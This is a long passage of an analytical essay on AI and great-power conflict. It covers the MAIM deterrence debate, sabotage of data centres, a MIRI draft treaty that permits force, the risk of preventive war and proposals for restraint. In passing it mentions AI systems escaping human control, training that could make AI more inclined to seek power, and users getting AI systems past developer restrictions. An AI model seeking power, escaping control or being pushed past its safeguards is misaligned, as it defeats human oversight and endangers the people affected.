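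Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would tell each other in advance what they might do and why. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and leave ordinary AI services alone. They would also let rivals verify what the data centres were doing, possibly with AI inspectors that could check a site without revealing its secrets.

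Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation. This request is awkward because many of the defenses that keep out a foreign government's saboteurs also keep out criminals and terrorists who want to steal a model.

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper doesn't make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it has elements of both. They predict that states will try to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whatever anyone recommends, and they recommend the measures above to make this less dangerous. A critic who thinks states would otherwise leave each other's projects alone will count every risk of sabotage against MAIM, while its defenders count only the risks that the measures would add.

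### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. The two arrangements have less in common than the names suggest:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the threat | A nuclear attack | An AI project that might bring dominance or loss of control |
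| When a state carries it out | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| Whether rivals can see the trigger | Usually, by radar and satellite | Only partly, by spying or agreed inspections |
| Whether the damage lasts | Yes, for generations | Perhaps only until the owner rebuilds |

Wildeford and Delaney add that a state under nuclear attack would know whom to punish, while a victim of AI-assisted sabotage might not. They also point out that both nuclear superpowers understood mutual assured destruction, but few officials yet understand MAIM.

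Hendrycks and Khoja think most of these comparisons are irrelevant. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so the saboteur's weapons don't have to survive a first strike. The victim doesn't have to know who was responsible either, because the prospect of losing the project should deter it anyway. They also set a lower standard of success, since MAIM only has to work for some years, until states can build something easier to verify.

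They compare MAIM instead to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which they call pre-emption. Under the definitions used here it would be prevention, since building a superintelligence is not an imminent attack. The comparison is more accurate than the one with nuclear deterrence, but not very encouraging, because a second war began within a year of the June 2025 strikes. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike the two countries MAIM is mainly about.

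### Deciding when to attack

A threat is useful only if the other side knows what will set it off. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing some line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor that line and explain it to the rival. The threatening state needs the means and the will to act. The punishment must outweigh the gain, and the rival must care about costs and benefits. He thinks MAIM fails first on monitoring.

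Hendrycks prefers to draw the line at the intelligence recursion, when thousands of AI systems do fully automated research. Abecassis objects that this is the last possible moment to react, and that some people expect the final stage to take only days or weeks. The approach may also be gradual, with AI doing a little more of the research with each new model, so that no single step looks worth a war. Schelling called this "salami tactics".

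A red line set earlier in AI development, such as a ban on models that could automate research, would be hard to apply. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. A model's abilities can also grow after training, as people find better ways to use it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from stolen documents and intercepted messages.

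In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on U.S. infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the power grid. States could begin with a vague threat and clarify it through regular talks. If all else failed, they could use a small act of sabotage to signal to a rival that it had gone too far.

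The power grid example is weaker than it looks. Everyone would know when a blackout had happened, even if they disagreed about how bad it was, but nobody outside a laboratory would notice the day AI took over the last part of the research. Vagueness about how severe an attack must be is easier to tolerate than doubt about whether anything has happened at all.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a forbidden project that it can't identify, and it needs inspections to identify one. To get inspections, it would have to threaten something it can find, such as a data centre doing permitted work. States could instead trade inspections voluntarily, since each wants to see inside the other's projects, but that would be arms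 control, and the threats might contribute little to it.

### How exposed are data centres?

The claim that rivals could easily disrupt an AI project is more convincing for the data centers than for the work done inside them. Hendrycks and Khoja note that training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in sites too large and hot to bury easily. Such sites are also hard to hide. OpenAI planned its campus at Abilene, Texas, to draw about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces.

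In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers lost service, and the company advised them to move their work to other regions. The attack confirms that a commercial data centre is an easy target for a state with drones. But these were general-purpose sites in countries without nuclear weapons, and deciding to strike a data centre in a nuclear-armed country such as the United States would be very different.

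Amazon's advice to its customers also suggests why destroying a building may not stop a project. A training run is harder to move than a bank's records, because tens of thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. But Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. An automated research programme would run many copies of a finished model, which needs less communication between chips than training does and is easier to spread out. The research programme, which Hendrycks most wants to deter, may therefore be harder to bomb than the training that precedes it.

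Wildeford and Delaney expect a sufficiently motivated state to go further and build hidden or hardened sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage would take a lot of time and effort, which would make its owner less competitive. Both claims can be true, in which case MAIM would work best in the near future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly conclude that sabotage could slow AI for a time but is unlikely to halt it permanently. They argue that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without a giant data centre.

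Cyberattacks may become less effective sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely used them to do severe, targeted damage, including in wartime. Future projects may also use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, states would have only missiles left, with no intermediate steps on the escalation ladder.

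### Delay and the choice to race

Abecassis argues that sabotage mostly just delays developers. They save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. Attacks on hardware seldom reach all of it, and even Stuxnet left most of Iran's centrifuges working. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams usually sabotaged each other, and both kept building, but more slowly. He admits this is a small sample.

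Suppose the leading state needs 24 months to reach superintelligence and its rival needs 30. If each loses a quarter of its progress to the other's sabotage, the leader will need 32 months and the rival 40. Both gain some time to make the technology safer, but the race continues and the leader's margin grows from six months to eight. To catch up, the rival would have to do considerably more damage than it suffers.

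Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, question whether the prospect of sabotage would change anyone's decision. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well try to continue. This goes a little too far, because a government that stops voluntarily keeps its data centres and can use them for other things. But the argument applies fairly well to sabotage that damages only a model.

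Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop such a state. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Rivals could make their strongest threats against the riskiest methods and so push it towards safer ones. If it ignored every warning, they would at least know its intentions. This sensibly defends sabotage as a way to slow and steer a rival, but it gives up much of the original promise that the threat would restrain everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja still expect that in practice no state would defy such a response.

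Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how a state's choice might depend on its rival's. The numbers, in arbitrary units, are what each outcome is worth to a state before and after they allow for the dangers of racing and the benefits of the alternatives:

| Outcome for a state | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races and the rival doesn't | 4 | 3 |
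| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| The rival races and it doesn't | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of numbers, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. With the second set, it does best by matching its rival. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 5*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, so it should hold back if *q* is more than one third. If sabotage would reduce the value of racing alone from 3 to 1, racing is worth 1 whatever the rival does, and the state should hold back if *q* is more than one fifth.

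So a threat of sabotage can help even if it isn't certain to succeed, because it can reduce how much a state needs to trust its rival for restraint to make sense. But the numbers in the game are based on a judgement about the risks, so they can't confirm it. The value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 partly because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence and cooperation to make it safer. The game also leaves out what happens if the victim of sabotage retaliates.

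### Escalation

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's most valuable project takes a large risk. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on much the same American policy to show that vague threats can deter. If that policy deters an attack on the power grid, it may also deter an attack on a data centre, in which case China's threat of sabotage under MAIM would not be credible.

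Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States would protect its projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. It would also preserve the chance of an outright American victory, which some in Washington may not want to give up.

A mistake could also start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system there. It might make this mistake if the rival had begun to hide its work. MAIM also requires leaders on both sides to believe that the threat is real. They may doubt it, because governments see training a model as normal business but would see bombing a data centre as an outrage.

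Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten rivals under any policy. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it had no hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of a bid for total dominance, which they think could be considered an act of war.

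Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race without MAIM would be dangerous too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree, and say they can't tell whether MAIM or a race without it carries the greater risk of nuclear war. But the claim about acts of war has little support in current law. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once officials understand the stakes. Until norms change, the state that strikes first will look like the aggressor to most of the world, including the target's public.

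Deterrence might also affect the AI systems themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that states would train their systems to police and outmanoeuvre a powerful enemy, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power. But if deterrence delayed development, researchers would have more time to learn how to control such systems. The two philosophers leave open whether states should pursue deterrence at all, and are more confident in supporting international cooperation.

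### A treaty that permits force

Abecassis ended his critique by proposing earlier limits on chips and data centres, which rivals could monitor. Seven months later, he and three colleagues drafted a treaty along those lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop the advance of general AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. Like the Baruch Plan, it combines international inspection with a threat of force.

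The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised work beyond certain limits as an attempt to build one. The main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
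| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Linked chips with more power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared and monitored facilities |
| Research that advances frontier AI or undermines verification | Banned |

These limits are strict. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations, and the limit in the Sanders bill is ten times higher. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, while the American rule on overseas data centres applies from the equivalent of about 760. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate the chips would reach the limit for further training of an existing model in about ten weeks, and the limit for a new model in about two years. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster of this size could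 therefore break the ban on large new models, but only very slowly.

The ban on research is meant to keep the limits on computing effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations could achieve in a little over four years what takes 10²⁴ today. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider restrictions on research normally a bad idea but see no alternative here. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers.

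### Who would decide

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would act only by consensus. Either country could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection, and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval.

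But the council can approve such an inspection only by consensus, so it seems the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country run its own verification, using spies and satellites as well as the technical body's data. It also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. These measures may well be the main checks on the two countries most able to build a superintelligence.

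Under Article XII, any member may take "protective actions" without a vote if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is breaking the main rules or intends to do so imminently. These actions range from cyber operations to seizing chips and bombing facilities. The member must act proportionately, explain itself publicly, stop once the threat is gone and take no territory. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, though presumably the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

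Baruch wanted to abolish the veto on punishment. The MIRI draft gets a similar result by letting each member judge for itself. A small state could in principle bomb a Chinese data centre and claim to be acting under the treaty.

A country can leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and most advanced chip-making equipment. The remaining members may still attack it if it later tries to build a superintelligence, and they may attack countries that never joined for the same reason.

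### Objections to the treaty

Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign a treaty. They propose starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency measures, and adding the rest as concern grows. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which is a small step of this kind, but Trump's opposition to global regulation is an obstacle to larger ones. The United States would also give up a lead by signing. Scher and colleagues reply that it would lose that lead in about six months if it stopped alone, whereas a treaty would stop China too.

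A system for tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. The paper acknowledges this risk and proposes safeguards, but argues that an unrestricted race would be worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a fair reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is distant or impossible, the world would have built the surveillance for nothing.

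The treaty also leaves many chips in existence. A country that openly cheated could start training at once, and the others might have little time to respond. Destroying the chips would give them a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues, but people would lose the AI services they already use. As a compromise, the draft treaty would gather the chips in a limited number of known places, where inspectors could watch them and where, Scher and colleagues say, other states could more easily disable them.

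The provision on force raises the most serious difficulties. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. But a treaty can't remove the legal protection of countries that never joined it. Most lawyers also reject force against threats that are not imminent, however large. One possible reply is that a superintelligence might leave no later chance to act. Some lawyers have made this "last window of opportunity" argument about Iran.

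Requiring "credible evidence" before sabotage may not be a strong safeguard either. American officials thought they had such evidence in 2002, when they wrongly concluded that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Mistakes could be more common with AI, because a cluster of chips looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

Members would also promise not to treat a proper protective action as a provocation or retaliate for it. A government that had just lost its largest data centre to foreign missiles would have a strong incentive to call the action improper. Between the United States and China, the promise would add little to the trust that already existed.

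Force is more plausible against a third country. If Washington and Beijing both wanted to stop a project elsewhere, they could cut off its chips and, if that failed, attack it without fear of each other. Kennedy sought this kind of cooperation from Khrushchev against China in 1963. If either broke the treaty, the other would go back to threatening sabotage, though it would know where most of the chips had been.

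## How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

A preventive attack over AI is probably unlikely for now, but the danger would grow quickly if leaders became convinced that a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In 2025, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND applied theories of preventive war to AGI and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also thought a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

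### What a leader would have to believe

Their analysis depends on four variables: the shift in power that a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The last variable includes the fear that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes these variables from the later version of their paper.

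A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the variables combine. Suppose a leader counts domination by a rival as a loss of 100 and a nuclear war as a loss of 150. The expected benefit of attacking is 100 multiplied by three probabilities: that AGI would enable the rival to dominate, that the rival would do so, and that an attack would prevent it. The expected loss from attacking is 150 multiplied by the probability that the attack starts a nuclear war.

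| Leader's view | AGI would enable domination | Rival would dominate | Attack would prevent it | Risk of nuclear war | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 80% | 80% | 50% | 10% | 32 | 15 |
| Doubts AI's power | 20% | 80% | 50% | 10% | 8 | 15 |
| Trusts the rival more | 80% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 12 | 15 |
| Expects the attack to fail | 80% | 80% | 20% | 10% | 12.8 | 15 |
| Fears escalation more | 80% | 80% | 50% | 25% | 32 | 37.5 |

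Only the leader in the first row attacks. A leader who gave even odds to each of the first three questions would also hold back, since the benefit would be 12.5. The probability of war could be low despite the enormous stakes because an attacker has to be fairly sure of several doubtful things at once.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which pressure to strike early could lead to military action. In the abstract of their working paper, they compared keeping a monopoly with preventing one as motives for preventive war. In the abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they still judge war improbable, but they compare the two as motives for preventive attacks. The new wording is more careful because a state could sabotage or even bomb a data centre without starting a war, so a limited attack could be more likely than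 war.

The state in the lead would be the more likely attacker, even though it has less to fear, because once it has AGI it will know what the technology can do. Before anyone has AGI, a worried state has to guess. The leader's new systems might also help it find targets and block retaliation, which would make an attack less risky and more effective. It may also think its lead will not last. But the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because it had so few bombs. An AGI monopoly would be more tempting to use only if it brought military power quickly.

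### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

The case for expecting an attack rests on the most extreme form of the commitment problem. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could by definition ignore everyone else, so nobody could punish it for breaking earlier promises, and its rivals would have to rely on its goodwill. They might do very well if it shared the wealth AI produced, and would much prefer that to a nuclear war, but they couldn't be sure in advance that it would share. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman therefore argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, partly because it could provoke the rival to attack.

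Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less certain and give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. Even so, Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept some risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

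Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem underlies much of this debate, doubts that AI would give anyone such an advantage. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear states could counter attempts to disarm them, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome their countermeasures. He also points out that a weapon, however well designed, still has to be procured and produced. A superintelligence might quickly invent a way to track submarines, but somebody would have to build the sensors and put them in the sea, and the country that owns the submarines might notice.

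Defending a nuclear arsenal against hacking may also be easier than it sounds. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. The paper adds that if AI takes months or years to advance from roughly human ability to superintelligence, China would probably have time to notice and respond, though a breakthrough could surprise it.

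Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, two of the RAND critics of MAIM, doubt that an attack would work. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, a point he first made with Mueller and Iskander Rehman. He also expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He argues that fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains, and that discoveries elsewhere will take years to test and manufacture. If so, there would be no single moment when either side could achieve domination, and no obvious moment for the other to strike.

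The two camps disagree about whether a lead in AI could let a state remove a rival's ability to retaliate before the rival could respond. If it couldn't, the weaker state would still have its nuclear weapons after the shift in power, and the stronger state could not safely demand very much. In the bargaining model, peace would then be worth enough to the weaker state that it would not need to fight. If AI could remove the ability to retaliate, the weaker state would lose that protection, and its last chance to use its weapons as a threat would be before the stronger state finished developing the AI.

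The sceptics have the better evidence on this point, since nuclear arsenals exist and nuclear states have spent decades hiding and protecting their forces from each other. Superintelligence does not exist, so nobody can test what it could invent. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They are right, but this doesn't establish the high probability that the severe version of the commitment problem requires.

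### What leaders believe

Leaders will act on what they expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. Burdette and Demelash, quoted by Clark, say an attack is most likely if leaders "believe that AGI will cause explosive growth and decisive military advantages". The risk is higher still if they expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. But if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

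Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a risk for people who advise governments. Persuading a leader of AI's power may make war more likely, because a leader who expects little from AI has no motive to attack anyone over it. In the table, only the leader's opinion of AI changes between the second row and the first, and that change is enough to cause an attack.

Keeping leaders ignorant is still a poor policy. Rendall and colleagues warn that the complacency which makes preventive war less likely also leads states to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Leaders who have ignored the subject might also learn about it during a crisis, when they have the least time to think. A good briefing would cover AI's power, but also how little an air strike might achieve and how easily it could escalate, which would move the other numbers in the table toward a lower chance of attack.

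Doubts about what AGI will be like may strengthen the pressure to act but may also deter leaders from taking great risks, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract of an analysis that draws on past shifts in power and nuclear proliferation. A government that cannot tell how near the danger is may imagine the worst, or may wait for better information.

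Neither government currently seems convinced that a decisive moment is close. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. But they warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep saying that it already is, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI "wins".

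Governments can also misread who they are competing against. The strongest American models belong to companies, not the government, but a Chinese general may still see them as a threat from the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's success as a sign of American state power.

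### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen the existing tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war, though they do not claim that AI alone would cause a war.

A Chinese government that feared American AI might see Taiwan as a less dangerous target than a data centre in Texas. A blockade could stop new chips from reaching American companies without an attack on American soil. American export controls have already cut China off from most of the best chips, so China would lose less than the United States if Taiwan's production stopped. An American government might fear instead that China would seize the factories and use them.

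China also has good reasons to hold back. The United States might fight for Taiwan, so the risk of nuclear war could be about as great as in a direct attack. A blockade would not affect chips that American companies had already installed, and those might be enough to finish the project that China feared. Cutting off chips would therefore work best several years before the danger was acute, when a Chinese leader would have the least evidence that it was real. A war over Taiwan seems more likely to begin for other reasons than over AI, but either way it could destroy much of the world's supply of AI chips.

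### Exercises and game models

No government has yet faced this decision, so RAND has asked people to act it out. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants respond to an imaginary crisis as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that recommendations depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Participants who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

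This result supports the view that beliefs drive the danger, because participants in the same scenario reached different conclusions depending on what they expected from AGI. Bypassing procedures is also worrying, because a sceptical official might use them to question the quality of the intelligence. But a more aggressive response need not mean an attack. The participants were also advising an imaginary American government, so the exercise is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would react, and none of them would have suffered the consequences of a mistake.

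Two other scenarios in the series dealt with different dangers. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan drawn up before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance, monitoring of proliferation, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence among the capabilities the government would need. These measures might also help in a dispute with China, because a government that can quickly find out what happened is less likely to blame a rival for an accident.

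RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also uses game theory. It begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow more if the two countries cooperated than if they sabotaged each other, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. He finds that each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

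The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition usually makes cooperation easier. Suppose a state gets 3 in each round if both cooperate, 4 if it cheats while the other cooperates, and 1 if both cheat. If it cheats, it gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, because the other side stops cooperating. It should cooperate if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. A breakthrough that could end the contest lowers that chance and raises the reward for cheating just before the end. Fear of a decisive advantage may therefore remove much of the incentive that long-term rivals normally have to cooperate.

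In the last version of his model, Root adds dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation. RAND's earlier *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly models each state as weighing the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks before deciding whether to speed up. Readers can use both models to work out what follows from a set of beliefs, but not to learn which beliefs real leaders hold. Both also treat each country as a single player, although American companies, agencies and presidents often want different things.

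### Promising restraint

If nobody could trust a dominant United States, it could try to make itself more trustworthy now. Patell and Guest examine how it could commit never to threaten another country's survival, even if AI made this easy. They call such a threat "trampling". Such a commitment would be difficult because a penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. American intentions may also change, because a new president takes office or because power changes the people who hold it.

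International relations scholars normally look for costly signals, which a state would not send unless it meant them. Many such signals don't work here. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to the United States whatever its intentions, and that an aggressive United States expects to gain another 100 by dominating its rivals later. A peaceful government would give up as much as 50 to send a signal that prevented the war, and an aggressive one would give up as much as 150. The aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice the peaceful one would, so China would learn nothing about American intentions from seeing it made.

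A public promise is better in principle, because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it, and other countries could do little to a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest see more potential in an escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and a dominant state might be able to take them back by force.

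The most direct solution would make trampling impossible, for instance by training AI systems to refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest find several obstacles:

- Users can often get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent.
- China would need to verify that the known systems were safe and also that no secret ones existed.
- Even a well-behaved AI might make an ordinary scientific discovery that somebody else could turn into a weapon.
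- An AI that helped to design its successor would have to pass the same restriction on to it, and so would every later one.

More modest steps are available sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Diplomats could keep repeating American assurances, which takes little effort but gives China regular evidence of whether American intentions have changed. Features built into chips might prevent some dangerous uses, but the technology may be several years away. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, though several together might be.

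They are more optimistic if China is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would abuse it. This fits the calculation above. If a Chinese leader is 80 percent sure that AGI would enable domination, preventing an attack requires the leader to believe that the chance of the United States using it that way is below 37.5 percent. If the leader is only 40 percent sure, the chance need only seem below 75 percent. American restraint is therefore least credible when it is most needed, which is when China is confident that AGI would enable domination, but China may never be that confident. American officials are making reassurance harder by announcing that they want "global AI dominance".

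Mazarr recommends a different kind of restraint, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. That might reassure a country that fears an attack, but it does little for one that fears domination, because that country would have a reason to break the promise. He accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to work, and adds that the United States should use new AI capabilities with restraint.

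### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

Other proposals rely less on promises, since these may fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War, and its aim is to avoid disaster during the race, not to win it or slow it down. Mazarr's version includes dispersing and hardening data centres, defending them actively and keeping the ability to retaliate. Burdette and Demelash also favour resilience, because rivals are less tempted to launch an attack that would achieve little.

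Protecting data centres and preparing for a rival's weapons affect the commitment problem differently. If the United States protects its data centres, China will expect to gain less from attacking them, as in the fourth row of the table, but it will fear American domination as much as before. It might even attack before the protection is finished, as Germans before 1914 expected Britain to do while the German fleet was still weak. Hiding the sites would also make it harder for China to see what the United States was doing, which could make China more suspicious.

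Preparing to survive a rival's breakthrough deals with the problem more directly, because it makes the shift in power smaller. If the United States could keep its nuclear forces and economy working after China developed AGI, it would have less to lose by waiting and less reason to attack first. But American defences would not reassure China. China would have to build similar defences of its own, and the United States would have to accept that these served American interests too. American and Soviet leaders came to accept something similar about each other's nuclear-missile submarines, though both sides kept looking for ways to sink them.

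### Sharing benefits and information

European states used to compensate their rivals when they gained territory, and the AI equivalent would be to share the benefits of AI. A promise to share future wealth has the usual weakness that a dominant country could stop paying. Sharing chips or advanced models now is more credible because the rival would already have them, but it gives up part of the lead that made the promise necessary. The United States has shown little wish to do that, and its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres goes in the opposite direction.

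Safety research is easier to share. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish any method it finds for keeping AI under human control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety, and think sharing research would signal a wish to avoid a race.

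Sharing safety research would make an accident less likely, which would weaken one motive for attacking a rival's project. It would not reduce the fear of domination, and could even increase it slightly, because an American superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owners would be a better tool for dominating China than one that might escape.

Information about each side's progress could prevent an attack based on a false alarm. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss AI, but AI systems are much harder to count than missiles, and tests of what they can do are often inaccurate. Rendall and colleagues also worry that the two sides could measure the balance of power differently and both go into a crisis expecting to win. Better measurements would reduce that danger, but they would make an attack more likely if they showed that one country was about to gain a decisive advantage.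 Inspections are therefore safest if they begin while neither side expects them to reveal such an advantage.
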